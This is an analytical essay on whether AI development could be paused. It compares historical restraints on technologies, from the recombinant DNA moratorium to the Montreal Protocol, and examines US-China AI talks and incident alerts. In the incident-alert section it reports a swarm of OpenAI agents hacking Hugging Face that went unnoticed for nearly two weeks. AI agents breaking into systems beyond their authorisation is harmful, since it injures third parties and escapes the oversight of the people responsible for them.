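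Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats a stable deterrent. This is plausible if both governments believe AI could give one of them a decisive strategic advantage. If only one believes this, it may attack over work the other considers routine. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research.

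The threat of sabotage could also make a negotiated pause harder to verify, because states that fear it have good reason to hide their computing power and spread it out. Supporters would prefer states to keep their computing power concentrated and disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is used for. That would require much the same inspections as a pause.

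## Technologies restrained before and after their harms were evident

Scientists and governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, sometimes when the danger was little more than a guess and sometimes after many people had died. If the difficulties of pausing AI early or late apply to technologies in general, most early attempts at restraint should have failed to win support, and late ones should have collapsed because the technology had become too valuable to give up.

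### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the combined DNA got into living bacteria, and Berg put the work on hold. A year later Herbert Boyer described a method that made such "recombinant" DNA much easier to produce, so many more laboratories could make it.

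In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

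The moratorium on recombinant DNA work lasted about seven months. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone observed it even though nobody enforced it. Katja Grace, who wrote the study, now argues for pausing AI as soon as possible. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued a detailed version in 1976, which required more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some experiments required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

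Grace's study suggests several reasons why so many scientists cooperated. The field was small, and its most respected members led the effort. They also asked for little. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, recalled that they made only a weak recommendation about a third kind of experiment because they expected more resistance to it. At Asilomar, a law professor's talk on legal liability for injuries from experiments frightened many scientists into backing guidelines. The NIH supplied more than 90% of the research money, which gave it great leverage over anyone tempted to ignore the guidelines.

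The feared dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. The moratorium shows that researchers will stop briefly on a suspicion, but we can't tell whether they would have kept the pause going if the danger had looked real and permanent. Grace found reasons to doubt it, since many researchers wanted to get on with their work and tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be.

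Congress considered prohibiting recombinant DNA research in the later 1970s, but Paul Berg believed that it lost interest because the biotechnology company Genentech was founded and then sold shares to the public. He later advised publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the public before corporate scientists came to dominate a field, because after that "it will simply be too late".

### Blinding lasers

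In 1995 at least eight countries, including the United States, Russia and China, were researching lasers that could blind enemy soldiers, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995). The weapons had hurt very few people. One of the first victims, according to the Red Cross, was an American soldier who saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 and instantly lost the sight in one eye. But the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that manufacturers were close to large-scale production, and that some of the lasers were as small as a rifle and could blind people several kilometres away.

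In October 1995, at a conference in Vienna, the United States reversed a 22-year-old policy and joined 43 other countries in approving a ban on blinding laser weapons (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The ban came into force in 1998. According to a Red Cross statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon before anyone deployed it on the battlefield.

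The ban is narrow. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses. It doesn't forbid research or manufacture, and it exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of legitimate military laser use. It also doesn't seem to cover lasers designed to blind people through binoculars, so it might not cover the injury to the American soldier, who was looking through a rangefinder.

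No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale since the ban, although nobody inspects for them. Armies gave up little by agreeing to it, because they kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and they have many other ways to disable a soldier.

### Editing human embryos

The norm against making genetically modified babies is another early restraint, with one known breach. Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all its descendants. Berg and Singer reported in 1995 that many scientists opposed even considering such changes without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. In 2015, after Chinese researchers had edited embryos in the laboratory, an international summit called it irresponsible to go further until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed.

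In November 2018 a journalist discovered that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui was trying to produce gene-edited babies. He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had already been born, with a gene altered to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

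One scientist with a modest team was able to break the norm, and colleagues who knew his plans didn't stop him. But the breach didn't start a race. Reputable laboratories had little to gain from following him, because parents who carry an inherited disease can usually have a healthy child by screening embryos instead of editing them. That may be changing, since several start-ups announced in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing.

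Agreement was also harder to reach than at Asilomar because the question was partly moral. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) attributes the conference's success in 1975 to the organisers' decision to discuss only safety, and argues that scientists are too self-interested to settle the wider questions alone. An AI pause raises both the safety question of how dangerous the models are and the wider question of who should decide.

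### The Baruch Plan

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what an atomic bomb could do. Ten months later, in 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work, license the rest and carry out inspections. The United States, the only country with the bomb, offered to destroy its stock and share its secrets. Its main condition, according to the University of Groningen's *International atom control urged*, was that no country could veto inspection or enforcement.

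According to the Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, the Soviet Union refused mainly because the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while leaving the United States far ahead until everyone had worked out the details. Soviet diplomats proposed that all countries renounce atomic weapons, but without any system of inspection, so each side was asking the other to take the bigger risk first.

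A fairer timetable might not have been enough to secure an agreement. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. It also didn't help that the United States tested another bomb 17 days after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

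Nuclear technology made inspection harder because the same materials could supply a power station or a bomb. Inspectors would have had to enter civilian plants as well as arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals of the period started from this dual nature of nuclear energy.

### Two attempts to stop nuclear tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and over the next few years scientists found traces of fallout in milk and human bone. Public alarm helped bring about a test moratorium in November 1958, which lasted 34 months without a treaty or inspectors.

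The two governments wanted to turn the moratorium into a permanent ban, but they couldn't agree on how to check for underground explosions. The Soviet Union feared that on-site inspections would expose how vastly it had exaggerated the size of its arsenal, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Weapons designers on both sides also wanted to test. The National Security Archive (2003) describes American pressure to test small battlefield bombs.

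In July 1961 Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume. The Soviet Union openly resumed testing on September 1, and the United States followed two weeks later. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had gained a head start by preparing for the end of the testing moratorium, without secretly breaking it.

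The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* recounts that the new tests caused more fallout and public anger, which pushed the governments back into negotiations. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could verify compliance with its own instruments, because such explosions are easy to detect from far away. The treaty left out underground tests, so no country had to accept inspectors.

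The 1963 test ban treaty has lasted for over sixty years, but it did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. Both superpowers carried out most of their tests after it, underground. France and China never joined and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The treaty mainly reduced fallout, which had worried voters most.

Matthew Barnett has cited the halt to above-ground nuclear tests as a temporary moratorium that became permanent. But the moratorium collapsed first, and the permanent rule that followed was narrower. It is hard to tell whether the first halt made the second easier. The first halt gave diplomats years of practice, but the way it ended left Americans with a lasting grievance.

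### The Biological Weapons Convention

Governments knew by the Second World War that disease could be a weapon, since Japan had used it in China. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme, partly because his advisers saw limited battlefield value in weapons that act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing and producing these weapons but has no inspectors.

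The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected this, but Moscow blamed bad meat, and outsiders couldn't confirm the cause for more than a decade.

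The violation became much clearer when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, fourteen years after the convention came into force. Ken Alibek, another senior official, followed him to the West in 1992 (CISSM, 2013). Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year, but Russia has since gone back to denying it. Even the defectors couldn't explain why the programme had existed because, according to the National Defense University, Biopreparat's managers weren't cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

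Meanwhile, the scientists at Asilomar relied on the treaty and left biological warfare off their agenda. Baltimore later said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone was keeping to the ban (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). An agreement that one side secretly ignores can therefore do more harm than no agreement, because it encourages everyone else to stop looking for the danger.

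### The ozone layer

The effort to save the ozone layer began before the harm was evident and became binding only afterwards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share information and authorised the UN's environment programme to start negotiating limits, but required no cuts.

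Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. According to EARTH Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Signed*, governments could act quickly because the convention was already in place. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists did not confirm until the following weeks that chlorine compounds were the main cause of the hole. So governments accepted binding cuts after seeing the damage, but before they were sure what had caused it.

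Substitutes made the CFC ban much easier. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which had about a quarter of the CFC market, had identified a leading replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. A company with a replacement can profit from a ban, especially if its rivals aren't ready. People could also keep buying refrigerators, so the ban took away nothing they would miss.

But having a substitute wasn't enough to make DuPont stop producing CFCs voluntarily. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three US senators to do so. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel had measured ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, the company said it would stop as replacements became available (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*). DuPont's ability to make substitutes can't have changed much in three weeks, so the new evidence probably changed its decision,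 perhaps by convincing the company that stricter rules were coming anyway.

The Montreal Protocol used trade measures to discourage countries from staying out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of some products that contained them. A country outside the protocol could still make CFCs, but it lost more customers each time another country joined. The bans also removed much of the incentive for factories to move to non-member countries. Poorer countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, money to help them do so.

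The protocol is still in force, and governments have tightened it several times. The EPA's *Ozone Layer Protection* notes that a 2016 amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons, which include DuPont's replacement, because they strongly warm the climate. Cheating still happens, but it leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply.

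### The cases side by side

| Case | What people knew when restraint began | Value to those giving it up | How others checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974 | Hypothetical dangers | High for science, but little commercial value yet | Colleagues in a small field | Seven months, until guidelines replaced it |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few reported injuries | Low | No inspections | Since 1998 |
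| Editing embryos, norm from the 1990s | Likely medical risks, no injured children | Low for most, because screening works | Professional disapproval and national laws | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two destroyed cities | Very high | Inspections without a veto (proposed) | Never adopted |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Fallout in food and people | High | Each side's own instruments, which could miss small underground tests | 34 months |
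| Partial test ban, 1963 | The same | Moderate, because underground tests remained legal | Each side's own instruments | Since 1963 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Wartime use and large state programmes | Low for the United States, apparently high for the Soviet Union | No inspections | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it from the start |
| Ozone, 1985 and 1987 | A theory in 1985, a hole by 1987 | Moderate, and falling as substitutes improved | National reports and air samples | Since 1989, with stricter limits over time |

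### Whether timing explains the results

The early restraints did better than the dilemma predicts. Scientists stopped experiments because they suspected harm, and governments banned a weapon that had barely hurt anyone. Of the five late restraints, two lasted, one collapsed, one was never adopted, and one was secretly violated on a huge scale.

Timing is an unreliable explanation, though, because the early cases also involved technologies that were easy to give up. Military value is the obvious alternative. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that success depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, and on whether political conditions make control feasible. Blinding lasers fit this account well, since most people find them horrible and few militaries need them.

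An early ban on a technology that later became valuable would distinguish between the two explanations, and air warfare provides a good example. In 1899, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, governments at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. This was a pause in the sense used for AI, with a fixed term and a technology that was still crude. When governments met again in 1907, aircraft looked promising, and several major powers refused to renew the ban. Aeroplanes were dropping bombs by 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

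The two nuclear test bans make a cleaner comparison, because the same countries tried to restrain the same technology within five years. Evidence of harm hardly changed between them. The treaty succeeded where the moratorium had failed because it let weapons designers keep testing underground. It also helped that compliance was easy to check, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly.

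Verification seems to have affected how restraint failed more than whether it failed. A government that wanted to test large nuclear bombs in the air had to leave the moratorium openly, so its rival could respond within two weeks, but a government could build biological weapons for years while remaining in the convention. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, which has mattered little because hardly anyone seems to want to cheat.

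The number of participants explains less than one might expect about whether restraint succeeds. A small field helped at Asilomar, but the Baruch Plan needed only two governments to agree to have a real chance, and they couldn't. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. An agreement is easier to negotiate among few participants, but that doesn't help if one of them badly wants what it would give up.

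The pattern that best fits these cases is that restraint depends on how much the least willing party must give up, among those whose cooperation is essential. Averaging across parties can mislead. Biological weapons looked nearly worthless to Washington, but the convention depended equally on Moscow, which valued them. He Jiankui is a partial exception, because the norm survived his breach. Producing edited babies gave him no power over people who followed the rules, so they had no need to copy him.

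Timing still matters if it changes how much people must give up to restrain a technology. They usually have to give up more as investors, armies and customers come to rely on it, and Berg saw this happen within a few years of Asilomar. With CFCs they had to give up less, because chemists had time to find replacements. Waiting can therefore help or hinder restraint, depending on what people do with the time.

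Relations between rival powers may matter more than the age of the technology. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) examined 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The trust that had followed the Cold War was disappearing, while nuclear and chemical weapons had not suddenly become harder to inspect in 2000.

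Wan and colleagues also found that nearly 40% of the treaties have no oversight. They conclude that the most durable verification arose when rivals had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. If so, high stakes can help a late agreement, provided that both sides fear each other's cheating more than they fear the inspectors, a condition that is hard to meet and so makes arms control rare.

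### The problem of choosing the cases

These cases are a biased sample, because historians and advocates are more likely to discuss appeals for restraint that worked than ones that everyone ignored. Asilomar is famous because it worked. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, calls its reputation "near-mythic", and it was commemorated with a fiftieth-anniversary conference.

If we remember successful attempts at early restraint more often than failed ones, we can greatly overestimate the success rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that people made 100 early attempts to restrain technologies and 10 succeeded. If we remember 8 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, our list has 17 cases and a success rate of 47%, when the true rate is 10%.

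A database of treaties has a similar gap because it omits proposals that never became treaties, such as the Baruch Plan, which may be the most relevant precedent for governments that want to stop a strategic technology. Evidence about inspections is even narrower. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in all other areas of arms control since 1945.

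Historians may also miss cases of restraint, because when a few researchers quietly drop a dangerous idea, there may be no treaty or newspaper story to find. Secret cheating can make a failed agreement look like a success. A list drawn up in 1985 would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, and countries may be secretly violating some agreements that look healthy today.

Even a perfect list of eight cases would be too short to settle much. Timing, value, substitutes, the number of participants and the ease of checking all vary at once, so several explanations fit equally well. Judging value in hindsight makes this worse. For example, it is circular to call blinding lasers unimportant because armies gave them up, and then to explain the ban by their unimportance. The United States kept the option open for 22 years, which suggests that somebody in the Pentagon thought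 the lasers were important.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for arms control but concedes that its central premise, that arms control reduces catastrophic risk, may be wrong. The direct comparison of the two test bans is probably more trustworthy than any count of successes, because it holds many other factors fixed.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

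AI in 2026 is already more valuable commercially than recombinant DNA was in 1974 or aircraft were in 1899. Most of the scientists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 worked in public institutions and depended on one funder, whereas most leading AI researchers work for private companies. Berg himself drew this contrast, according to Quartz. No single agency could enforce a pause on AI research by withholding grants. The nuclear comparison has the same weakness, because governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, as BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out.

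A pause would also target an activity that is harder to restrict than those covered by most of the lasting agreements. The laser protocol limits use and transfer but still lets armies do research. The partial test ban limits explosions that instruments can detect thousands of kilometres away. A halt to training would limit development itself, as the Biological Weapons Convention tried to do, although a large data centre is easier to spot than a germ laboratory.

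AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's replacement for CFCs. That replacement only had to keep food cold, and it worked just as well if everyone else had it too. During a pause, existing AI models could serve many customers, and specialised systems might provide some of the medical and scientific benefits that people hope for from more general ones. But neither would satisfy a government that wants general superiority over a rival.

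Trade measures might carry over to AI better, because AI developers everywhere need advanced chips from a few suppliers. Countries that joined a pause could refuse to sell those chips to countries that didn't. But the Montreal Protocol's penalties worked partly because the largest markets had joined. The United States and China are the world's two largest economies, and either would still have its own customers if it stayed out of a pause. China also has a growing chip industry, and the United States has the power to disrupt everyone else's.

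The Vienna Convention is a useful precedent for agreeing on a procedure before agreeing on limits, but ozone negotiators had more time. Thirty months passed between the convention and the Montreal Protocol, and the limits didn't begin to apply until 1989. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow more than 300-fold in thirty months. Negotiators would be setting limits for systems very different from those they first met to discuss.

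## Prospects for mutual restraint between the United States and China

Nearly all of the most capable AI models come from the United States or China. If either country stayed out of a pause, its companies could keep developing AI, and the other country would soon have a strong reason to resume. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, conclude that no framework for governing AI can be effective without both countries. Other countries matter to a long pause because some make essential chip equipment and others could host data centres, but they couldn't sustain one if the United States or China rejected it.

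### The size of the American lead

The American lead looks small when we compare models and large when we compare chips. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described China in September as slightly behind in the most advanced models. The Chinese account of the NSA's cryptography restrictions included an estimate that the lead was 90 days. If that is right, and both countries are improving at the pace METR measured, American models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as Chinese models can. These are rough estimates.

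Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending export controls, so he had a reason to stress the gap. But his estimate is plausible because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

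Chinese developers may have kept up with weaker chips partly by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Lim and Kok report that on September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of this kind. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives more credit to Chinese researchers' inventiveness. Both explanations could be partly right, and the proportions matter for a pause because the more a developer relies on copying, the more it will slow down when the leader stops.

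The American lead may also be larger than public models suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and outsiders know little about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

Leavy (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that China is ahead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, far more than any rival. Downloads show popularity rather than ability, and automated systems can inflate the count by downloading the same model repeatedly.

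A mutual halt to frontier training would roughly preserve the American lead at the frontier and the Chinese lead in open-weight models. Other kinds of restraint would affect the two countries less evenly. Under Dario Amodei's September plan for a slowdown, Leavy points out, a developer should be able to withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible once other people have downloaded it. Leavy objects that this requirement would handicap American open-weight developers, but if it applied to both countries, it would restrict the area where China is strongest.

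### How the lead affects willingness to pause

A hypothetical example shows how a government's lead affects its willingness to pause. Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and a pause carries 5%. The winner of a race gets all the influence that AI brings, while a pause divides it by agreement, and each government cares only about its own share. A government with a 90% chance of winning can expect 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, from racing. A pause is worth 0.95 times its agreed share, so the government would need a share of at least about 76% to prefer pausing.

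| | American chance of winning a race | Smallest share the United States would accept | Smallest share China would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American lead | 90% | 76% | 8% |
| Small American lead | 60% | 51% | 34% |
| Parity | 50% | 42% | 42% |

The two minimums add up to about 84% in every row, so there is some division that both governments prefer to a race, as long as they agree about the odds and can trust each other to comply. The terms and obstacles differ from row to row.

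With a large lead, the United States could stop and still have time to respond if China cheated, but it would be giving up a victory it expects. China has the most to gain from halting its rival, but it would have to sign an agreement that left it far behind, much like the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

A small lead allows more equal terms, but it leaves less time to respond to cheating and makes it easier for both sides to think they will win. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 90% and Beijing puts its own at 40%, the United States wants a share of at least 76% and China wants at least 34%. Those shares total more than 100%, so the two governments could fail to agree on a pause even if they held identical views of the danger.

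Leaders can most easily defend equal terms at home when the two countries are at parity. But a country that cheated would then take the lead immediately, so inspectors would have to work much faster.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The two governments held their first official talks on AI's risks and global governance in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan in 2025, both governments said they would continue to cooperate on AI.

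Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. Two months later the governments had announced few details, as Vincent Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. On September 20 Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

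Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later produced two commitments on AI. The countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another meeting by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The White House announced the commitments in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China issued a nearly identical text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

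The White House text calls the subject of the dialogue "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't a negotiation about superintelligence in the usual sense of AI that surpasses people at everything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that American officials said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

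Neither commitment limits AI development. A government could comply with both by attending the meetings and reporting accidents, while training models as fast as it liked. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) confirms that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which didn't stop either government from building more warheads.

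The two governments have left the channel's basic rules unclear. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC they had agreed that at least "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good, but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at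 Third Summit*, 2026).

Bessent announced something more specific the next day. He first said that the leaders wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The second version is much weaker, because an army could follow it and still let AI choose individual targets. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to keep AI under human control but mentions no military agreement.

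A week later, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The arrangement may require little change, since Amodei had already said in June that a human makes the final decision in American strikes.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session took place. The session was still upcoming as of two days before the Shenzhen summit, and neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor the reports of Bessent's remarks mention a separate meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

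### What each government wants

Trump opposes slowing down. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he spoke favourably of minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress AI. The White House lists "Lead the World in AI" first among the priorities on its website. Bessent argues that a lead for American laboratories is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

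The usual argument for this position is that slowing down helps China catch up. Leavy gives two ways to win, by owning the open-weight models everyone builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and thinks Amodei's plan would put both at risk. This is a good argument against an American slowdown that China doesn't join. If both countries stopped, though, China wouldn't catch up unless it cheated or kept copying existing American models. Disagreement about a mutual pause is therefore mainly about verification and security at the laboratories.

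Chinese leaders talk more about safety, but they don't propose limiting development either. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also called for joint efforts against the misuse of AI and said that AI must remain under human control. *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the point about misuse after the summit.

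Preventing misuse is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. A pause would restrict that ability. "Human control" could in principle justify a limit on development, but the Chinese statements do not define the phrase.

Opinion is divided in both countries. Amodei wants a slowdown but believes a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in grave danger, so even he isn't offering to give up the American lead. Sanders and Casar want a mandatory halt. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Bessent disagreed publicly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but played down the disagreement after Shenzhen.

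Chinese scholars also disagree with one another. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua researchers, argues that some dangers are too large for any country to handle alone and wants experts from both countries to discuss frontier risks and testing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the pause Anthropic suggested in June. It notes that Anthropic published the proposal three days after filing for its IPO, and that freezing the field would have protected the company's position.

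The Fudan analysis also argues that a pause would be impractical because companies could train models secretly in private data centres, several generations of models would appear while diplomats negotiated, and no agreement could cover thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source projects. The last objection is the weakest, since few of those groups can afford the chips for frontier training.

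The most awkward issue for Washington in a mutual pause is military work. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology firms, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether a pause at American companies covered their work for the armed forces. Americans could ask the same about China, where the state has even more control over private firms.

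### Parallel safety measures

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would make its own models safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to share testing methods and learn what precautions the other side was taking.

The two countries would have to choose carefully what to share, because a test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it. Sheehan thinks Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model, for example, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He adds that China has useful experience of its own, because it requires companies to register and test models. He finds that China's detailed rules haven't dramatically slowed innovation.

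Neither side needs to trust the other for talks to work. Sheehan thinks officials can usually tell from a serious conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk, even if they can't be sure what those counterparts will do. That could help if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show it too, because a government that knows nothing about its rival's precautions will tend to assume the worst.

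If each country gains more by racing whatever its rival does, better information won't change the outcome. Parallel safety could even make a pause less likely, because governments that believe their models are safer have less reason to stop. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe might accept that tradeoff, but it means safety cooperation won't necessarily lead to a pause. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may not be enough.

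Another difficulty is that each side wants to spy on the other. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue helps the United States see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and that without it Americans could hardly learn how to exploit those vulnerabilities. She was trying to persuade sceptical Americans that talks serve their interests, but Chinese officials could take her remark as a reason to reveal very little. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in arms inspections.

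### Incident alerts

An alert system would mainly prevent an accident from becoming a conflict. Xiao Qian warns that governments will find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunctioning AI from a deliberate attack. In July, for example, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American company. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might well have blamed the US government. Sun Chenghao, another of the Tsinghua researchers, suggests that the two countries name contacts and agree on categories of incident and emergency procedures, which they could do without first trusting each other.

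But Washington can only report incidents it knows about. According to Sanders' office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what some of its agents were doing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubts that the governments will use the channel effectively, and Lim and Kok call the absence of private companies a major gap. The precedents aren't encouraging either. When American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

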